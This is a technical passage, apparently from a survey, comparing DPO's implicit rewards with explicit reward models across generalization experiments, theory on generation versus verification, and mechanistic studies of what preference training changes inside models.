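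They then tested other explanations. The benefit of on-policy responses did not seem to come simply from added data, since nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, they built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still raised the DPO policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They accept that DPO's weaker control over drift from the reference model contributes to the gap, but note that adding the missing KL penalty has not fully closed it in other work.

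Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If a simple rule is enough to judge summaries, the reward model will learn it, and reinforcement learning then optimizes a policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent and so needs more data to find a good one. They prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting the preference pairs directly over the smaller set of policies, provided that the network can represent them.

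It may seem odd that DPO can't find the same simple rule, since its policy defines a reward too. Their answer is that a policy stores the reward in a more complicated form. With β = 1 and no reference model, the best policy's score for its next token, up to a constant, is

Q(yₜ) = log Σ exp( r(x, y) ), summed over every response y that begins with y₁, …, yₜ

To get the first token's probability right, the policy has to account for the rewards of all the responses that could follow it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combined value a soft Q-value. An explicit reward model only has to score the finished response. For example, to judge a route through a maze, you only have to check that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to find the route you have to know which way to turn at every square.

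### When learning a reward adds nothing

The explanation predicts that RLHF has no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which leaves the policy almost nothing to plan. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and online DPO starting from the DPO policy won 23.2%. On full-length summaries, online DPO had raised the win rate of the same-size model by almost 10 points.

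The other test made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. The models never saw the human summary, so an accurate reward would have to contain its text, and a policy with that text could copy it. Online DPO changed the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358. This test is weaker evidence than the one with two-word summaries, because a reward model that can't predict the hidden text would be of little use under any explanation.

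Online DPO's lead should also disappear with unlimited data, because the preference pairs would then determine the policy completely. When they trained on different fractions of the dataset, the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They conclude that the summary dataset is far too small to reach that limit. That may be right, but the explanation doesn't predict how much data it would take for the lead to start shrinking, so a constant lead does little to confirm it.

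There is better evidence that judging summaries is a simple task. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, but making the policy larger did improve the summaries.

Swamy and colleagues also compared the rewards themselves by measuring the probability that each gave to the human choice on held-out pairs. For the smaller model, the probability was 59.3% for the explicit reward, 56.7% for a policy trained without a reference model and 52.6% for DPO's implicit reward. For the larger model, the figures were 61.0%, 59.8% and 54.5%.

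These figures probably exaggerate the gap because they are not reward accuracies. The DPO runs used β = 0.05, so a probability of 52.6% means the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected summaries differ by only about 2. A reward could rank every pair correctly with differences that small. The DPO runs also used a learning rate ten times lower than the explicit reward model's, because low rates produced better policies. A fairer comparison is to let each reward choose the best of up to 25 sampled summaries, since the choice depends only on how the reward ranks them. With enough samples, the explicit reward still chose the best summaries of the three rewards, and DPO's implicit reward chose the worst.

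Using a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose among its own samples still improved its win rate. The reward could identify summaries better than those the policy usually generated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a policy can evaluate answers only as well as it can generate them.

### Does DPO need a larger network?

A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, applies the argument to model capacity. It reports that writing high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that a network needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It attributes the difficulty to the softmax, which turns a model's logits into probabilities. A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of them rare, and DPO adjusts all their probabilities at once.

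For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising the first token's logit by 1 raises its log probability by only 0.24 and lowers the other two by 0.76 each. The paper proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward, so that the same change would raise the first token's score by 1 and leave the others alone. It reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective and suggests doing the same in PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that relies on implicit rewards.

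The modified score is no longer a log-ratio of probabilities, so the proof that a policy is optimal for its own reward doesn't apply to it, and the implicit reward becomes more like an explicit one. Limited capacity can't explain every gap, since in the 2025 experiments with 2,000 training pairs, the implicit reward fitted those pairs almost perfectly but still trailed on familiar data.

### A policy can judge answers that it cannot write

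Razin and colleagues reject the third step of the argument. Suppose that every response to a prompt x is either correct or incorrect, and let C(x) be the set of correct ones. They call a reward a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt and every such pair of responses,

r(x, correct) ≥ r(x, incorrect) + δ

A reward like this has perfect accuracy on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can be a verifier with margin δ even if

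π(C(x) | x) ≤ π_ref(C(x) | x) · exp(δ/β)

To separate correct from incorrect answers by a reward gap of δ, training needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). The proof uses the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective when every correct answer has reward δ and every incorrect answer has reward 0. This policy's implicit rewards keep the gap of δ, and because the normalizer Z(x) is greater than 1, the probability of correct answers rises by less than a factor of exp(δ/β).

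If δ/β is 1, the factor is about 2.7. A reference model with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer becomes a policy with a chance of less than three in a billion. That policy ranks every pair correctly but almost never writes a correct answer. This also holds for longer problems. If the reference model's chance halves with each extra element of the problem, so does the policy's.

However, the factor depends heavily on β. If the margin δ holds against every incorrect response, the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least exp(δ/β), so a policy that judges answers with a large margin at a small β does have to get better at writing them. The table uses β = 0.1 and the same starting chance of one in a billion.

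| Margin δ | Predicted share of people preferring the correct answer | Factor exp(δ/β) | Chance of writing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.7 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 62% | 148 | 148 in a billion |
| 2 | 88% | 485 million | 33% |

Perfect accuracy needs only a tiny margin, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Suppose the correct answer is a nine-digit number and the reference model guesses each digit at random. In the first row, the policy from the proof chooses the first digit almost at random. It favors the correct last digit, with a probability of 23% instead of 10%, only when the first eight digits are right, so it just has to recognize a nearly complete answer. In the last row, the policy must get the first digit right 39% of the time, so it has to know something about the answer before writing any of it. The argument about Q-values is therefore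 strong when the margin is large compared with β and weak when it is small.

Real training requires less than the last row suggests, because the loss covers only labelled pairs. A policy can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs by moving probability from the rejected answers to unlabelled wrong answers. It then ranks the pairs confidently without becoming better at writing correct answers.

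Razin and colleagues tested whether a policy must learn to generate good answers in order to judge them, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. A route is easy to check by confirming that each step follows an existing link, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. Razin and colleagues trained both implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B with three seeds.

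| | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Correct cycles generated | 0 | not applicable |

The policy never wrote a correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data, yet its implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one. This refutes the claim that a policy must be able to generate good answers in order to judge them. The task favors the implicit reward, though, because a wrong route contains at least one step between unconnected points, and a score summed over tokens can penalize that step directly. Faults in an essay or a summary are usually harder to locate.

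Results on ordinary data also count against the argument. Mathematics and code are standard examples of tasks where checking is easier than writing, yet the implicit reward did better on those pairs after training on chat data. When Razin and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics problems from the same dataset, both kinds of reward scored about 97%.

### Why DPO policies may still trail RLHF policies

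Razin and colleagues agree that a generation-verification gap may explain why DPO policies often write worse answers than RLHF policies. Their objection concerns only reward accuracy. A policy can have high reward accuracy because it judges answers well, yet rarely write a good one. RLHF can use accurate judgments to improve generation by sampling many responses and reinforcing the best, whereas ordinary DPO stops once it has fitted the preference pairs.

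Even RLHF needs the policy to write a good answer occasionally. If the chance of a correct answer were one in a billion, the policy would almost never produce one for the reward model to reward, however accurate that model was. The explanation is more plausible for tasks like summarization, where a few of 25 samples may be clearly better than the rest. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of RLHF to grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations over many turns, but their experiments cover only short summaries.

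## Sensitivity to exact wording

If a policy can judge answers that it cannot write, something else must explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. In the same 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues argue that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response, and an explicit reward more on its meaning. If so, training on a preference pair should carry over to paraphrases of the two responses much less in an implicit model than in an explicit one.

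### One training step on a pair

Razin and colleagues work out how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of another response. If the learning rate η is small, the change is −η times the inner product of the gradient of that response's reward and the gradient of the loss on the pair. These gradients are hard to interpret for a whole network, so the researchers assume that training changes only the last layer. In an explicit reward model, the last layer is a vector u that turns the final internal state into a score. In a language model it is the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

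Let h(x, y) be the internal state after the network has read prompt x and response y. The explicit reward is the inner product ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩. A step on a pair with prompt x changes the reward of an unseen response y′ to a prompt x′ by

Δr(x′, y′) = η · w · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) ⟩

As in the DPO gradient, the weight w is the probability under the current reward that a person would prefer the rejected response. The unseen response gains reward if its internal state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's, and its wording matters only through its effect on that state.

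The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its formula compares each token of the unseen response with each token of the two training responses:

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · w · β² · [ S(chosen) − S(rejected) ]

S(v) = Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ · ⟨ h(c′ₖ), h(cₗ) ⟩

ρₖₗ = 1[ y′ₖ = vₗ ] − π(y′ₖ | cₗ) − π(vₗ | c′ₖ) + Σₜ π(t | c′ₖ) · π(t | cₗ)

Here v is the chosen or rejected response, and vₗ is its l-th token. The context cₗ is the prompt x and everything in v before vₗ, and c′ₖ is the corresponding context for y′ₖ, the k-th token of the unseen response. The term 1[ y′ₖ = vₗ ] is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

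The inner products play the same role as in the explicit formula, but each one has a coefficient ρ, which lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the tokens. If the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and similar internal states raise the reward as they do in an explicit model. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, in which case similarity to the chosen response lowers the reward.

Suppose in both contexts the policy gives "sure" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over other words. The chosen response continues with "sure". For an unseen response that also continues with "sure", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. If it continues with "certainly", ρ is −0.48, and for a word with a probability near zero, ρ is about −0.08. The synonym has the lowest ρ because training makes "sure" more probable partly by lowering the logits of the most probable alternatives.

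### Two unseen words

The rejected response also contributes terms, which can offset some of this. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers. The training data marks "yes" as preferred to "no" and doesn't include "sure" or "nope". For the explicit model, suppose the internal state has two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for tone, with "yes" at (1, 0.2), "no" at (−1, 0.2), "sure" at (0.9, −0.4) and "nope" at (−0.8, −0.5). For simplicity, let β be 1 and let the prompt's internal state have length 1.

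| | yes (chosen) | no (rejected) | sure | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ρ with "yes" | 0.34 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| ρ with "no" | −0.36 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in implicit reward, divided by ηw | 0.70 | −1.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Change in explicit reward, divided by ηw | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.8 | −1.6 |

The explicit model raises the reward of "sure" almost as much as that of "yes" and lowers the reward of "nope" almost as much as that of "no". The implicit reward of "sure" falls even though it means the same as the chosen answer. It falls exactly as much as that of "nope", so the step does not favor either word over the other. Both fall because "yes" was already more probable than "no", so raising the logit of "yes" and lowering that of "no" by equal amounts takes probability from every other word. If "no" had been more probable, both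 would have gained.

Theorem 2 in the paper generalizes this example. It assumes that the internal states are fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of reward model are able to fit the training pairs perfectly. The reference model is the starting policy, and training is gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The test pairs consist of one-token responses that never occur in the training data. Three results follow:

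- Both kinds of reward model reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs.
- The implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training.
- The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest vector u that scores each chosen training response at least 1 point above its rejected partner.

The second result holds because gradient descent never changes the unembedding vector of a token that is absent from the training data. The softmax normalizer does change, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The two implicit rewards therefore stay equal, and a tie counts as half right in the accuracy score.

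The explicit model's guarantee depends on the internal states of agreeing and disagreeing answers not overlapping. If they overlapped, the separator would rank unseen answers badly, and the explicit model might too. The implicit reward scores 50% however well the states separate the two kinds of answer.

The one-token assumption is the most restrictive of the three. A held-out answer of 300 tokens consists almost entirely of tokens that occur many times in the training data, so real implicit rewards can learn something about new responses. Im and Li proved in 2025 that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can also generalize well to unseen prompts if the possible responses stay the same. Real training changes all the weights, which adds terms that depend on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues leave those terms out of their formulas and test whether their conclusion still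 holds in experiments that train every weight.

### Agreeing and disagreeing in new words

The first of these experiments resembles the example above. Each prompt is a question about whether a language model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues took the prompts from a public set of model evaluations, using 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". For the test they wrote paraphrases with different words, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each.

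| Accuracy in percent | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, training prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Original wording, new prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100 | 1.9 |

Changing the prompts affected neither reward, but changing the words almost completely reversed the implicit reward while leaving the explicit one unchanged. Other learning rates, and values of β from 0.005 to 0.1, gave similar results. The explicit model's success also fits the theorem. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the starting models' internal states, and it ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the other models.

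An accuracy of 2% is far below the theorem's 50%, so the implicit reward must systematically favor the rejected paraphrases. The choice of phrases may have contributed. Two of the four original rejected responses begin with "My", as do both paraphrased chosen responses, whereas the paraphrased rejected responses begin with "I". Training lowers the probability of "My" as a first word, which counts against both paraphrased chosen responses. The analysis predicts this kind of dependence on wording, but paraphrases with other openings might have scored well above 2%. The small spread between seeds doesn't rule this out, because all the runs use the same few phrases.

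### Reworded, translated and unrelated data

The larger experiment used six models and 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The explicit model did better on familiar data, and the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. To create token-level shift, Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses in the UltraFeedback test pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible and, separately, translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the rewritten responses by hand and found one whose meaning had changed.

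For the models trained on RewardMATH, the mathematics pairs in RewardBench count as a token-level shift because they cover the same subject in different words. The chat and code pairs count as a domain shift.

The table also includes a third kind of scorer, the generative reward model. The language model is given a prompt, a response and a question about whether the answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the reward. Like the implicit reward, this reward comes from the language model's output probabilities, but the response's tokens are used only as input.

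| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

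The generative model's results look like the explicit model's in every row but the last. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it suggests that the problem comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using the language model's output probabilities in general.

The UltraFeedback results support the explanation less clearly than they seem to. The explicit model was more accurate on reworded responses in all 18 matched runs, by 10.8 points on average, but it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Rewording lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, so the two were about equally sensitive to it. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit reward's, by 10.7 points compared with 3.0 in French and 9.0 compared with 3.4 in Spanish.

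Razin and colleagues respond that held-out UltraFeedback pairs already involve a token-level shift, because their responses resemble the training responses in meaning but differ in wording. On this view, most of the implicit reward's loss in performance occurred before any responses were reworded. This explanation is plausible, but any other weakness of implicit rewards on familiar data would produce the same results. Rewriting may also remove the differences in style that led GPT-4 to prefer one response, which would lower both scores for a reason unrelated to the rewards.

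RewardMATH gives the sharper test. Both kinds of reward learned the training task almost perfectly, but only the implicit reward's accuracy fell sharply when the wording changed. The subject matter is the same, so it is hard to see what else could have produced a gap of 47 points. The explicit model's 98.8% is suspiciously high, though, since it exceeds its accuracy on familiar pairs. All of RewardBench's mathematics pairs can be ranked by telling human-written solutions from a language model's. If the RewardMATH pairs offer the same cue, the explicit model may have learned to use it. In that case, the explicit reward still transferred what it had learned and the implicit one didn't, but what transferred was probably not mathematical judgement.

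The implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback scored 73.7% on these mathematics pairs, 22 points higher than those trained on mathematics. The formula for ρ suggests why training on a closely related subject could hurt. Each coefficient multiplies the similarity between two internal states, so a training pair has its largest effects, good or bad, on responses with similar content and hardly affects others.

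That would explain why domain shift doesn't hurt the implicit reward more than the explicit one, but not why the implicit reward does better there. Part of the answer could be that the implicit reward sums over tokens, so it directly reflects the small differences between working and buggy programs in the code pairs, whereas the explicit model's final internal state may barely change. Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work. The implicit reward also wasn't better under every domain shift. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of reward scored slightly below 50% on all four versions of the UltraFeedback test set, and the implicit reward led only on code.

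### Reward margins

Besides accuracy, Razin and colleagues measured the absolute reward margin, which is the size of the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards on that test set. The division makes the two kinds of reward comparable and removes the effect of β on the scale.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
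|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The explicit model's margin is larger in every row. The researchers count this as a second advantage because some of them had earlier proved that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward barely distinguishes between responses.

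But the absolute margin doesn't measure whether the reward ranks a pair correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model had an average margin of 1.09 and an accuracy of 51.3% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so its large reward differences were almost unrelated to which solution was correct. The implicit reward had nearly the same margin, 1.06, but an accuracy of 73.7%. A large margin speeds up reinforcement learning towards whatever the reward favours, and on those pairs the implicit reward would have been the better guide.

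### Other differences between the two rewards

Razin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to test two of the differences between the two rewards besides their dependence on tokens.

An explicit model reads only the internal state at the end of the response, when the network has seen all of it. The implicit reward uses the states before each token, some of which come from half-finished sentences and could be misleading. To test whether this causes the gap, researchers trained an explicit model that averages the states over all the response's tokens before scoring. It behaved like the ordinary explicit model, so reading intermediate states doesn't cause the gap. The researchers add that intermediate states might still matter for responses whose last word reverses the meaning.

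The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability, but the version without a reference model had the same strengths and weaknesses, so this term doesn't cause the gap either.

Both tests use one model and one training set, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment. Still, together with the generative reward model, they leave few differences that could account for the gap. In slides for a talk on the paper, Razin and colleagues suggest that the result helps explain why reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model often produces better policies than DPO. The experiments don't test this, since they only score existing responses and don't compare responses written by the trained policies.

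### The conflict with the 2024 results

Lin and colleagues had found that implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, and that explicit rewards were better at reasoning after training on UltraFeedback. The conflict is most likely due to the number of training pairs, but the settings also differ in most other respects.

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
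|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | about 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes over the data, explicit | 1 | 5 |
| Passes over the data, implicit | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate, explicit | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, implicit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Choice of settings | Best validation accuracy for each kind | Same learning rate and passes for both |

The disagreement about familiar data arises partly because the 2024 average covers three training sets, only one of which is UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback alone, the explicit model led by 2.7 points for Gemma-2B and 2.6 for Gemma-7B, and was level for Mistral-7B. So the explicit model also led on familiar UltraFeedback pairs in most of the 2024 runs, but by far less than 10.6 points.

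Separate tuning accounts for some of the remaining difference. In Lin and colleagues' search with Gemma-7B, the explicit model led by 3.0 points when both models were trained for one pass at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with β = 0.03 for the implicit reward. With the best settings for each, it led by 0.9 points. Tuning therefore helped the implicit reward more, but a change of about 2 points is small compared with a gap of 10 points.

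The wording explanation suggests why the amount of data would matter. A set of 100,000 pairs contains many more ways of phrasing a good answer than a set of 2,000, so a held-out response is more likely to share phrases with the training data, and the penalty for unfamiliar wording should be smaller. Small training sets are also easier to memorize. Razin and colleagues trained until the average loss was below 0.04. At β = 0.01, a pair with that loss has a gap of about 320 between its two log-ratios, which is a very large change in the policy to fit 2,000 examples.

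The 2024 results on reasoning also fit. The explicit model did better after training on two of the three datasets, and the implicit reward did better only after training on Arena, by far the smallest. But the datasets differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence for a trend.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Researchers have since cited the result mostly in connection with process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* extends the concern to reasoning formatted differently from the training examples. A log-ratio reward trained on one model's solutions may rank that model's complete answers reasonably well but fail to find the wrong step in a solution that is laid out differently. The paper attributes this to the training target, not the log-ratio. Standard training constrains only the total reward over a whole response, so many ways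 of dividing that total among the tokens fit the labels equally well, including ones that reward formatting. The paper's method keeps the log-ratio but also trains it on partial responses, and it finds wrong steps more accurately.

This partly contradicts Razin and colleagues' view that any reward computed from token probabilities will depend on wording. The two views are compatible if a better training target reduces the problem without removing it. The 2026 paper tests reasoning steps and doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing, so it can't settle the question.

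*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also treats poor generalization as a known weakness of implicit process rewards, but attributes it instead to the noise that arises when the reward for every token is derived from a single final outcome. That problem would exist even if all the test responses used familiar words.

Evidence on released models is still limited. *RMGAP* includes paraphrases, but only of the user's request, not the responses, so its DPO results provide little evidence about token-level shift. In the Reward Auditor tests, replacing words with synonyms slightly lowered the confidence of one DPO model and had no significant effect on the other. These effects were far milder than the collapse in the agree/disagree test, and the developers of both models trained on much larger preference sets than the 2,000 pairs or fewer behind the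 2025 results.

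## Where preference information sits in the model

When an implicit reward ranks paraphrases badly, the network may lack the information to rank them, or it may have the information but not use it when assigning probabilities to the response's tokens. The relevant places to look are the network's hidden representations (its internal states), the unembedding matrix that turns them into next-token probabilities, and the difference between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's.

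Information can be lost at either of the last two steps. Suppose the first coordinate of a state records whether the last line of a solution was wrong, but the first coordinate of every token's unembedding vector is zero. A linear reward head could detect the error perfectly, but the next-token probabilities would not depend on it. If the information does affect the policy's probabilities but affects the reference model's equally, the effects cancel in the log-ratio.

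### Three ways to read the same starting model

Razin and colleagues also worked out how the generative reward model learns. This model's reward for a response is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the response is correct. Training raises the probability of "Yes" after chosen responses and of "No" after rejected ones.

Its learning formula shows why it behaves like the explicit model on reworded responses. Suppose the model is undecided and gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each after any response. If only the last layer changes, one training step changes the probability of "Yes" for an unseen response by

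Δr = η · 0.25 · ⟨ h′, h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

Here h′ is the state after the unseen response and the question, and the other two are the corresponding states for the training pair. Apart from the constant, this is the explicit model's formula. The words of the response affect only the states, because the two possible answers are always the same.

The table shows accuracy in percent on individual test sets after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

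| Test set | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

On mathematics, the log-ratio separated solutions that the other two methods could not tell apart. A poor explicit reward is therefore no better evidence that a model lacks preference information than a poor implicit reward is. However, the researchers trained all the weights separately for each kind of reward, so each row compares three different networks. The results show what each method can draw out of a starting model with 2,000 preference pairs, not what a single finished policy contains.

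The agree/disagree experiment gives more direct evidence. Before DPO training, a linear separator on the models' states could already rank the paraphrases that the implicit rewards got wrong. The information was therefore in those states, but DPO training did not make the log-ratio reflect it.

### Linear heads on frozen networks

Other researchers have trained only a small scorer and kept the rest of the network frozen. ArmoRM, the explicit reward model that led the RewardBench table shown earlier, was trained this way. But its developers froze a network that had already gone through reward model training, so its score is weak evidence of how much preference information an ordinary language model's states contain.

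*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal states, picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. Both beat simple rules such as choosing the longer reply. Letting the network read both replies together added only about 0.7 percentage points.

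Lin and colleagues trained every weight of their explicit reward models, which scored 71 to 72% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Part of the gap may come from differences between the starting models, but it suggests that full training does more than read out what the states already contain. Kirin's earlier versions reported 95.2% and 84.5%, and the third version withdrew both figures after correcting the evaluation. People disagree so often on this data that 95% was never plausible, which is a good reason to distrust very high probe scores on it.

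*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also finds preference information in pretrained models and uses probes to label more pairs for preference training.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear head on a frozen model that processes images and text. What the head learned depended on which layer it read and which comparisons it was trained on, and heads with similar benchmark scores had different strengths. Retraining the head on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

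### What DPO changed in GPT-2

In the best-known study of DPO's internal effects, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text. They first fitted a linear probe on the model's states to separate toxic from harmless internet comments, and it was 94% accurate on held-out comments.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" uses a probe trained to detect toxic text to find where GPT-2 medium produces toxic language. Each of the model's 24 layers has a block with 4,096 pairs of vectors, called keys and values. The more closely the model's current state points in the direction of a key, the more of the matching value the block adds to the state. Some values strongly promoted swear words and insults.

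The DPO dataset contained 24,576 generated pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. The table shows an automatic toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| With the probe's direction subtracted from the last layer | 0.245 | 23.6 |
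| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic keys made ten times larger | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. The value vectors that promote toxic text hardly changed, and each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, which moved it away from the keys that trigger those vectors. Enlarging seven of these keys triggered the vectors again and returned toxicity to its original level without raising perplexity.

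If the altered policy in the last row writes toxic text as readily as the original model, its implicit reward, which is its log-ratio to that model, probably no longer penalizes such text, even though almost all of the network is unchanged. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues didn't compute the implicit reward. They also tested only one small model from 2019 and one behaviour, using artificially generated pairs.

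### Does DPO apply the same shift everywhere?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *D-STEER* that DPO mostly adds one fixed vector to the model's states. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on chat data and compared its final-layer states with the original model's on held-out prompts. The shifts for different prompts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to the average shift mostly above 0.9. Adding a steering vector to the original model's states improved its alignment scores up to a point, after which the text degraded. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO-trained model's states nearly restored the original behaviour.

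One study concludes that DPO teaches models to behave well without changing what they believe, but its experiments don't measure beliefs. The study also kept the token embeddings fixed, so any effect of training had to appear in the hidden states. Razin and colleagues' analysis instead fixes the hidden states and changes only the last layer. Ordinary DPO training can change both.

If the claim were exactly true, the implicit reward would be very limited. Let v be the fixed shift and uₜ the unembedding vector of token t. Replacing each final state h with h + v gives token t an implicit reward of

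β · [ ⟨uₜ, v⟩ − log Σₛ π_ref(s) · exp(⟨uₛ, v⟩) ]

The first term is a fixed score for the token. The second varies with the context but is the same for every token that could come next. Such a policy would therefore favour "superposition" over "entanglement" by the same amount in every sentence, whichever word was correct.

The Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that DPO can learn more than a near-constant shift. The correct and incorrect routes list the same points in a different order, so the fixed scores add up to the same total for both. Only the second term could separate them, and it depends on what the reference model expected, not on which links exist. Yet the implicit reward ranked almost every test pair correctly. A near-constant shift may still describe what DPO does with general chat data, where much of what labellers reward is tone and style. Raina and colleagues also measured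 the shift on prompts, whereas an implicit reward depends on the states throughout the response.

Research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its states while it runs, suggests the same. A single vector can capture some preferences. *YaPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, BiPO, that trains such a vector with a DPO-style loss while the model's weights stay frozen. *MetaSteer* (2026) also uses a DPO loss, but trains an adjustment whose effect depends on the context. The paper compared this method with single-vector steering on 150 concepts and found that a single vector worked well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for things like how an argument is framed.

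Studies of individual network components also find more change than a single shift suggests. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) measures how much each component pushes the model towards or away from a chosen behaviour. It reports that DPO substantially reorganizes these effects and can weaken the opposing ones without always removing them. These results are compatible with a simple overall shift, because large changes in separate components can partly cancel by the last layer.

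Researchers disagree about which layers matter. Lee and colleagues found small changes spread across many layers, while Raina and colleagues found the simplest structure in the upper layers. *Alignment may be localized* reports that in at least one model, the effect of preference training is concentrated in a few middle layers. These studies used different models and methods of measurement.

### Probes on DPO-trained policies

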